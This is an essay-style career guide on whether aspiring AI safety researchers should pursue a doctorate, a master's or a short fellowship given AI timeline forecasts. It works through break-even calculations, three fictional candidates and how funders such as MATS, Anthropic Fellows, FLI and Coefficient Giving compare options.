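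A single test result or one forecaster's new median can't justify that much confidence. The evidence would be stronger if several companies were using AI systems to complete research projects that take people months, and outsiders had confirmed the results. It would also help if forecasters using different methods agreed on a date within a few years. The most relevant evidence concerns the student's own work. If AI systems can already choose and carry out the experiments the student is learning to do, the rest of the degree may add little.

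Other good reasons to leave have nothing to do with timelines. By the end of year two, a student might find that they still have no say over their research, that their supervisor rarely has time for them, or that a job they could get now would teach them more. These are easier to judge than the date of transformative AI, and they directly affect p and m. Before starting, a student can write down what they expect to see by the end of year two, which makes it harder to lower the standard later.

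### How students leave

An applicant who accepts an offer in spring can still change their mind before September. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends telling the prospective adviser about any doubts. Some departments let people defer for a year, but the applicant should ask whether the funding and the supervisor would still be available.

Nanda says that once students have started a doctorate, it is often easy to take a year's leave of absence. That lets them try a job without giving up their place, though the move may become permanent. In *I dropped out of my PhD*, samzliu describes taking leave to work on a start-up, able in theory to return but not planning to. A supervisor may give a student's project to someone else during the leave, so it's worth agreeing beforehand what will happen to it.

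Many American programmes award a master's degree to doctoral students who have passed enough courses, often by the end of the second year. Students who leave early then have a recognised qualification, but it adds little if they already had a master's when they enrolled. British universities may award a research master's for a shorter thesis.

An internship lets a student and an employer try each other out while the student keeps their place. One machine learning researcher, who writes as yobibyte, did four during a doctorate at Oxford, at NVIDIA, Facebook, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. After a three-year doctorate in Singapore, Fuzhao Xue (2024) joined Google DeepMind, where he would report to a former internship mentor. Neither example involves safety research, but the same companies employ safety researchers.

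### What makes it harder to leave

Supervisors put time and grant money into their students. If a student leaves after two years, the supervisor may have to abandon a project and may be less willing to write a reference. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* also warns of harm to the wider safety community, presumably because supervisors who have lost several safety-minded students may hesitate to accept more. Its author suspects that independent-minded students in general are especially likely to leave, not only those interested in safety.

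Visa rules can remove the option. An international student's right to stay usually depends on being enrolled, so a leave of absence may mean leaving the country. A commenter on the same post called higher education one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work in the United States. For someone who needs that permission, the doctorate may be worth more than m indicates and also be harder to leave. Before starting, they should ask the university what a master's degree and an unfinished doctorate would each allow them to do.

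Students also find it hard to abandon something that has already taken years. In *I Quit my PhD*, drmaciver guesses that almost every doctoral student thinks about quitting once a month. drmaciver had long said "Obviously I'm not going to quit my PhD", and the hard part was admitting that quitting was allowed. The years already spent are gone either way, so a comparison of staying and leaving should include only the years ahead. That can favour finishing, as the table above shows for year four.

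Nanda has heard of supervisors who try to delay students' graduation to get more research out of them. In the 60/40 example, a sixth year at the same output raises the break-even multiplier from 1.31 to 1.40. Applicants can check how long a supervisor's previous students took to graduate and ask those students why.

#### Depression among doctoral students

Depression and anxiety are common enough among doctoral students to affect this decision. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* combines 16 studies of 23,469 doctoral students and estimates that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression (95% confidence interval 18–31%). Across nine studies, the estimate for anxiety was 17%. The results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the risk in a particular department.

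Surveys like these can't show whether the doctorate caused the symptoms. *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from Swedish prescription records. Before starting, future doctoral students used psychiatric medication at about the same rate as similar people with master's degrees. Their use then rose throughout the degree. In the 2024 version of the study, the increase reached 40% by the fifth year, and use fell notably after the average time of completion.

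The 40% is an increase over the earlier rate, not the share of students who started taking medication. Codera's *Does doing a PhD affect your mental health?* puts the share of active students receiving it in 2016 at almost 14%. Use rose in every group of subjects except medicine and health, and for natural sciences and technology it was still higher seven years after the doctorate. Prescriptions also depend on whether people seek help, so they are an imperfect measure of illness. Still, the timing and the similar starting point make it hard to attribute the whole increase to the kind of person who does a doctorate.

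If depression halves a student's output for one of the five years, p falls from 0.50 to about 0.45 and the break-even multiplier rises by only 0.03. These figures leave out most of the harm to the student. Nanda knows many people who were miserable during a doctorate and others who loved it. He would turn down a place with a famous supervisor whose students describe a bad experience.

### A shorter degree

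A student on a shorter programme loses less by being wrong about the deadline, even if they don't notice in time. The next table gives the multiplier each route would need in the 60/40 example and in its short worlds alone. It assumes that a taught master's student does no useful research and that everyone else works at half the rate of the direct path.

| Route | Break-even m, 60/40 example | Break-even m, short worlds only |
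|---|---:|---:|
| Five-year doctorate | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Four-year doctorate | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| Three-year doctorate | 1.17 | 1.52 |
| Two-year master's | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| One-year master's | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Twelve-week fellowship and one-year extension | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Four-month fellowship | 1.02 | 1.04 |

A three-year doctorate is much easier to justify than a five-year one if it teaches the same things, but it may not, because the student has less time to recover from a failed project or try a second research programme. British students often take longer than three years, so the four-year row is a safer guide for them. A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training, several of which specialise in AI, but puts their acceptance rate at only about 10%.

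A master's degree makes most sense for someone who lacks a research background or needs the degree to enter a European doctorate. It usually comes with no stipend, and many students pay fees. In the table, a two-year master's needs a slightly higher multiplier than a three-year doctorate because the student produces nothing during the course. A course with a large research project can do better. SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025) describes a master's student who was doing safety research in Tegmark's group at MIT and had just won a doctoral place at Berkeley.

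### Fellowships of a few months

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) and the Anthropic Fellows programme both pay people to carry out a safety project with an experienced mentor. The MATS details in the table come from its *Frequently asked questions* for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The Anthropic stipend figure comes from the company's job description for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026.

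| Route | Length | Pay | Mentoring | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year doctorate | Three years, often nearer four | Stipend or salary | Depends on the supervisor | About three-quarters of British students eventually finish |
| Master's degree | One or two years | Usually none | A supervisor for the thesis | Vary by course |
| MATS | 12 weeks, plus 6–12 months for some | $1,600 a week, $19,200 in total, plus housing and travel | At least one hour a week | About 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety or security |
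| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, with a possible extension | $3,850 a week, about $67,000 in total | Close work with Anthropic researchers | Over 35% later joined Anthropic full time |

The MATS employment figure comes from *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a recruitment post. It doesn't show the fellowship's effect, because MATS chooses people who are already likely to succeed. It made offers to about 120 of about 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort. Results soon after a fellowship also look less secure. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed 36 fellows who had stayed on after the main programme. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety, but only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations and 33% were doing independent research. Another 22% were pursuing a doctorate, and 17% hadn't found employment.

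Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited the program with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and people can misjudge what helped them. But if the answers are roughly right, a fellowship can in a few months provide much of a doctorate's value as a credential and source of contacts.

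Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its programme since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it. The newest fellows may not have had time to publish. Fellows don't need a doctorate or earlier publications, and they get about $15,000 a month for computing. The earlier job description gave higher figures from a smaller programme, with over 80% of fellows producing papers and over 40% receiving full-time offers. The share of offers isn't directly comparable with the share who joined, since some people decline.

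Neither programme gives someone much practice at choosing research questions. Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and the fellows choose from them and help to shape them. A MATS fellow who meets a mentor once a week gets 12 meetings in the main programme, or about 64 in total if the meetings continue through a one-year extension. Gleave's argument for doctorates relied on more than 200 meetings over five years. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply for the extension, so a fellow with a strong project and the mentor's support can realistically hope to get it.

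A fellowship may not lead straight to a job either. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees said that hiring was extremely selective and that AI automation was raising the standard. Visa support also differs between the programmes. MATS arranges J-1 visas for the United States but can't help with visas for its London office, and Anthropic requires fellows to have their own permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

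A fellowship can also come before a doctorate and help the applicant decide whether to start one. The MATS cohort that begins on 19 January 2027 finishes on 10 April, a few days before many American departments expect an answer to their offers. A fellow who applied for doctorates in December would by then have twelve weeks of safety research experience, a mentor who could judge their work, and perhaps an offer to extend the fellowship, which they could compare with the doctorate.

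## Work through complete cases, for a candidate and for a funder

Most people who applied in December will know their offers by mid-April 2027 and can then run the calculation for a real choice. The three fictional candidates below each have an offer of a five-year doctorate that starts in September 2027. They differ mainly in what they would do without it.

As in the 60/40 example, the deadline falls either in the ten years after the doctorate starts (the short worlds) or in the following twenty (the long worlds), with every date equally likely within each period. E is the expected number of useful years during the degree, and L is the expected number after it. If the short worlds have a 90% chance, E is 3.9 and L is 2.6. At 60%, E is 4.25 and L is 6.75, and at 30%, E is 4.6 and L is 10.9. The break-even multiplier is again 1 + (1 − p)E / L.

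| Person | p | Plausible m | Break-even m, 90% short | 60% short | 30% short |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hannah, no research offer | 1.0 | 1.1–2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omar, offer from a well-mentored safety team | 0.4 | 1.0–1.4 | 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Ruth, wants to start a new theoretical agenda | 0.7 | 1.2–1.8 | 1.44 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

The ranges for m are guesses about how much more each person would achieve after the doctorate than after five years of their own alternative.

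### Hannah: no research offer

Hannah has finished a short fellowship and applied for safety jobs without success. If she turns down the doctorate, she will work independently on grants that cover about half of each year. As a student, she would also spend about half her time on useful safety research, so p is 1.

She gives up nothing by enrolling, even if the deadline falls in 2029. If it falls after she graduates, any m above 1 puts her ahead. Her m is near 1.1 if independent work would teach her almost as much as the degree, and near 2 if the degree takes her from half-time to full-time research. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* describes a doctorate for people in her position as more a good place to develop a plan than a backup plan.

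A job would change the answer. Suppose a safety team might hire Hannah after one year, and she would then do twice as much research as she does alone. If no team hires her, she carries on alone. A doctorate would eventually get her to the same output as the job. If the chance of a short world is 90%, she should turn down the doctorate only if she is at least 47% sure of getting the job. This threshold rises to 67% if the chance of a short world is 60%, and to 75% if it is 30%. The real thresholds are somewhat higher, because a student can also keep applying for jobs and leave when an offer comes.

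Her supervisor also matters. If work on an unrelated grant takes up most of her time and p falls to 0.4, she needs the multipliers in Omar's row.

### Omar: an offer from a good team

Omar can join a safety team where an experienced researcher would meet him several times a week. His other option is a doctorate in a general machine learning group, where courses and his supervisor's projects would reduce his useful output to 40% of what it would be in the job.

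He would learn a lot in that job, so his range for m is low. One reader of Gleave and colleagues thought that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills about as well as most doctorates, and probably somewhat better, which would put m at 1 or below. Another reader, who had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, gets advice from a manager and many other researchers and has spent a lot of time exploring their own research directions, but warned that the case was unusual. The range goes as high as 1.4 because Gleave thinks few people become research leads by carrying out other people's ideas.

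At 90%, Omar would need a multiplier of 1.89, far outside his range, so he should take the job. At 60% he should still take it unless he is confident that m is at the very top of the range. At 30% the choice is open. If m is 1.2, the middle of his range, the doctorate can't do better than tie with the job, even if a long world is certain.

Before accepting, Omar should find out what work the team would give him. If he would mostly fix other people's code and rarely see the mentor, m might be 1.6. The doctorate would then be 1.5 units ahead at 60% but still behind at 90%.

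He could also take the job and apply for a doctorate later. Gleave and colleagues think a year or two of carrying out other people's research can be a good start even for a future research lead. New students often begin much like apprentices to older ones, and those who arrive with strong engineering skills may be able to skip that stage, which raises p. They warn that a stipend that feels generous after an undergraduate degree feels painfully small after an industry salary, so they advise living on a strict budget while in the job.

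### Ruth: a new theoretical agenda

Ruth has an idea for a mathematical approach to alignment, and no team has advertised a job working on anything like it. Without the doctorate, she would pursue it alone on grants. A supervisor has agreed to the topic and she needs hardly any computing power, so most of what she would lose as a student is the time spent on courses and teaching.

Ruth should benefit more than most people from having a mentor. Gleave and colleagues think that working without one is a fairly small disadvantage in the study of how AI models work internally, because experiments there quickly show whether an idea is any good. The disadvantage is greater in subjects where such evidence comes slowly or not at all, and Ruth could spend two years on a proof before finding that it leads nowhere.

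At 60% and 30%, even the bottom of her range justifies the doctorate, though only barely at 60%. At 90%, the break-even multiplier of 1.44 falls inside the range, so she ends up 0.6 units behind if m is 1.2 and 0.9 units ahead if m is 1.8.

The supervisor's agreement is the input to check. If Ruth spends most of the degree on other topics despite it, p might fall to 0.3 and m to 1.2, and the doctorate would then be the worse choice at all three probabilities. Even a good supervisor might have her spend the first year or two learning to do research, as Gleave and colleagues recommend, if necessary on other people's ideas and on subjects unrelated to safety. If that lowered her p to 0.5, her break-even multipliers would be 1.74, 1.31 and 1.21, and the lower part of her range would no longer be enough.

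Theoretical ideas can also take years to reach AI developers. A three-year delay raises Ruth's break-even multiplier from 1.44 to 1.55 at a 90% probability, and by only about 0.02 at the other two probabilities, because it affects her work with or without a doctorate. But at 90%, the delay removes 40% of the value of her work on either path. If she expects such a delay and an early deadline, she has more reason to reconsider working on theory than to reconsider the doctorate.

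### When timelines matter

If the chance of a short world rises from 30% to 90%, the break-even multiplier rises by about 1.05 × (1 − p). That is zero for Hannah, 0.32 for Ruth, 0.63 for Omar and 1.05 for someone who would produce nothing as a student (p = 0). Timelines therefore matter more to this choice the lower p is. For Hannah, they affect how much she gains from the doctorate but not whether she should do it.

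This helps explain the disagreement between Alex Lawsen, who wrote in 2023 that the choice doesn't depend much on timelines, and some of his readers. Lawsen argued that different timelines change the relative value of the options only a little, while personal fit changes it a lot. He described a doctorate as close to an entry-level research job, and said that people who skip it also spend their first couple of years learning the basics. Both points imply a high p. He is right about Hannah's case, and about Ruth's unless she is nearly certain of a short world.

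One critic accepted that fit was important but rejected Lawsen's claim about timelines. The critic thought it was false if it meant that people should give their timelines little weight whatever those timelines are. Lawsen might instead have meant that the timelines most likely to be correct happen to leave the decision unchanged, but the critic thought he would then need to say how his advice would change with other timelines.

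Omar's case supports the critic. With m at 1.4, the doctorate leaves him 1.6 units ahead at 30% and 1.3 units behind at 90%, so whether it benefits him depends on his timelines. Fit matters about as much for him, as Lawsen would expect. Raising m from 1.0 to 1.4 at 60% improves the result by 2.7 units, while moving from the 90% timeline to the 30% one improves it by about 2.9.

Lawsen and the critic also disagreed about whether the safety community should work out how many of its members ought to do doctorates. The critic thought that number had probably fallen as forecasts moved earlier, while Lawsen doubted that setting such proportions first was a sensible way to allocate people. Even if the critic is right about the total, that would not by itself give Hannah a reason to change her plans, because the people who should switch are those with offers like Omar's.

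### Common errors

A wrong answer often comes from the way someone set up the calculation, and the table gives a sign of each mistake.

| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for the median | The calculation contains one date | Omar at 90%: break-even of 6.40 instead of 1.89 |
| Reading "within ten years" as "in about ten years" | Five years of study always leave five of work | Omar: 1.60 instead of 2.80 |
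| Counting the student as idle | Every programme gets the same score | Hannah at 60%: 1.63 instead of 1.00 |
| Crediting the degree with all later growth | The comparison is with the applicant of today | Omar: m of 2.0 instead of 1.24 |
| Counting the same urgency twice | One reason appears beside two adjustments | Ruth at 60%: 1.52 instead of 1.32 |

Planning for the median is most harmful when the median falls just after graduation. If the chance of a short world is 90%, Omar's median deadline is in spring 2033, leaving him less than seven months to use a degree he finished in September 2032. If the chance is 30%, the median is in 2043 and the error hardly matters, because the break-even multiplier is 1.28 instead of 1.26.

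A reader of Gleave and colleagues pointed out the confusion over "ten years". If transformative AI is coming in *about* ten years, five years of training leave about five years of work, but *within* ten years could mean nine years or one. In the table, "within ten years" means that every date in the decade is equally likely.

The same reader also used "within ten years" to mean a 50% chance of arrival in ten years. If the yearly chance is constant, Omar's break-even multiplier is then only 1.25, lower than for either of the other meanings, because half the probability lies beyond year ten. When someone says AI is "ten years away", it helps to ask which of the three they mean. Another reader objected that research can be worth doing even if it isn't useful in every possible world.

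People who assume that a doctoral student does no useful work usually call the doctorate a five-year delay. The actual delay can vary widely, as two commenters on the same post show. One, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, thought that a student outside AI safety wastes most of the five years and spends less than 1% of the time practising how to develop and judge research programmes. The other expected doctoral students to spend most of their time on research, ideally on AI safety, and gave Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, as an example. The two are describing different kinds of doctorate, so an applicant has to find out how much time a particular position leaves for research and whether that research can be on AI safety.

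Omar could make the opposite mistake by crediting the degree with doubling his output, when he would achieve most of that gain in the job if he improved by 10% a year. At 60%, where he needs 1.38, this mistake would lead him to turn down the job, which is the better option.

Counting urgency twice is harder to notice. Suppose Ruth gives a short world a 60% chance but triples its weight because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. That is equivalent to a probability of 82% and raises her break-even multiplier from 1.19 to 1.32. If she later mistakes the 82% for her forecast and triples the weight again for the same reason, the multiplier rises to 1.52. With m at 1.4, only the second tripling changes her decision. Lowering the value of later research each year because the deadline may have passed is the same mistake if the survival curve already accounts for that.

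### What a funder should compare

A funder can't rank Hannah, Omar and Ruth by p or m, because each is relative to that person's own alternative. Hannah has the highest p because her alternative is the weakest. To compare the three, the funder needs a common unit, such as one year of research in Omar's job.

Suppose Hannah would produce 0.5 units a year on her own and Ruth 0.7. With a 60% chance of a short world and m at 1.5 for both women, the doctorate adds 1.7 units to Hannah's expected output and 1.5 to Ruth's. With m at 1.2, it reduces Omar's by 1.2 units, so a funder who persuaded him to leave his job would be paying for less research. If a five-year award costs $60,000 a year, or $300,000 in total, $1 million buys 5.6 units from people like Hannah or 4.9 from people like Ruth.

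Those figures assume that nobody would enrol without the award. Most American doctoral students in computing get free tuition and a stipend anyway. If there is an 80% chance that Hannah would do the same doctorate on the university's money, the award adds only 0.3 units on average, or 1.1 per $1 million. Most of the money then replaces what the university would have spent.

An award can still add a lot of value by letting someone who would enrol anyway choose their topic. Suppose Hannah would produce 0.2 units a year on her supervisor's grant and 0.5 with the award. The award then adds 1.3 units during the degree, or 4.3 per $1 million, even if it makes no difference to her later career.

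The funder should also subtract whatever it would have spent on the alternative. If it would otherwise have given Hannah $40,000 a year for independent work, the doctorate costs it only an extra $100,000, and each extra dollar buys three times as much. If Omar turns down the job, his team will probably use the salary to hire somebody else, so the funder can count either the replacement's research or the saved salary, but not both.

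### A five-year award

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, offers the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship to students who plan to work on preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, the fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension. At universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, it also pays a stipend of $40,000 a year, or $200,000 over five years, though Oregon State University's notice about the most recent round, *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, gives $40,000 as a maximum. Fellows also get a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing.

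FLI lists 17 fellows, eight of whom started in 2022 and three in 2026. The 2022 group includes Casper, the student the commenter held up as an example, and Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The list doesn't show what the fellows would have done without the money.

Unusually, fellows must acknowledge FLI's view that working for a company, even on its safety team, is bad for humanity on balance if the company is racing to build AGI and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. A fellow who takes such a job within two years of completing the fellowship must give half their gross pay to a charity that they and FLI agree on.

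If a short world has a 60% chance, those two years would contain about a fifth of the useful time someone like Hannah could expect after graduating, and if it has a 90% chance, about a third. A fellow who plans to do safety research at one of those companies should consider the condition when deciding whether the award is worth having. Funders can also disagree about the value of that research. One might count a year on Anthropic's safety team as a full unit, whereas FLI would give the move a negative value.

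Nobody could apply in autumn 2026 for Future of Life Institute (FLI) funding for a doctorate starting in 2027. FLI had paused all its fellowships, including postdoctoral awards and doctoral awards on AI governance in the United States and China. Its *Fellowships* page said the pause was "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future" and gave no date for reopening. FLI gives no other reason, so applicants can't infer from the pause when it expects transformative AI to arrive.

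### Support that can change each year

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, still accepts applications for its *Career development and transition funding*, which covers master's degrees, doctorates, internships, independent study and periods of career exploration. People in any country can apply at any time, and the funder aims to decide within six weeks. It doesn't expect applicants to know which universities will admit them, so Ruth could apply before she had a place. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and its own career grants, but would make the final decisions itself.

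Coefficient Giving's criteria match the funder's calculation above quite closely. It wants to support people who can't otherwise find enough money, or whose existing funding restricts their research or requires a lot of teaching. It may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from elsewhere. Grant holders must report other income and any change in enrolment, and Coefficient Giving may then change the amount or length of the grant.

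Two of its past recipients describe what they would have done without a grant. Cecil Abungu, who studies law and AI at Cambridge, says he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his doctorate. A funder could count the research time the grant saved him as a rise in p. Bryce Cai used a grant to move from a computational biology start-up into AI safety, and estimates that he would otherwise have done so several months later. A funder should credit the grant with those months, not with his whole career in the field. Coefficient Giving chose which recipients to feature, so their results are probably better than average.

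The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on problems involving several AI systems or groups of people, renews its doctoral fellowships annually for at most three years. In the 2026 round, every fellow got some support, and the strongest candidates could also have their living stipend topped up to $40,000 a year. Fellows can change their research plans but have to keep working on cooperative AI. That excludes most work on making one AI system follow one person's wishes, so many alignment researchers wouldn't qualify.

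Applicants can't rely on getting this award either. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports choosing 14 fellows from 240 applications, about 6%, in *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). It invites applications for the next round until 20 December 2026 and offers money for computing, conferences and wellbeing (*2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*).

A three-year award may leave a student without independent funding in the years when they could do the most. Suppose Ruth had such an award and went back to her supervisor's grant for the last two years, so that her output in those years fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Her break-even multiplier would rise from 1.19 to 1.28 at 60%, and from 1.44 to 1.64 at 90%. With five years of funding, she could turn down the supervisor's project and try something that might not work until year four. She could get some of this benefit by paying for her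 first two years another way and applying for the shorter award as a current student.

Annual renewal lets a funder stop paying if the student changes subject, though a five-year award can have that condition too. Annual renewal also lets the funder react if transformative AI suddenly looks much closer. But by year four the student usually has good reason to finish even if it will arrive soon, so withdrawing the money then could waste most of what the funder had paid for.

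Renewals also take up staff time, which may be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new member of its AI grantmaking staff would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that person, the money would usually go out a year later. Spread over about 2,000 working hours, $30 million is $15,000 an hour, so someone who spends 20 hours assessing a doctoral award delays $300,000 of other grants by a year. If the chance of a short world is 60%, a year's delay makes research about 6% less likely to be in time, which reduces the value of those grants by the equivalent of $18,000.

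The post was advertising jobs, so its author had a reason to emphasise the shortage. But if the estimate is right, $18,000 adds little to the cost of a $300,000 award and is more than an entire $15,000 top-up. A funder that short of staff should assess small awards very quickly or give a few students enough money for the whole degree.
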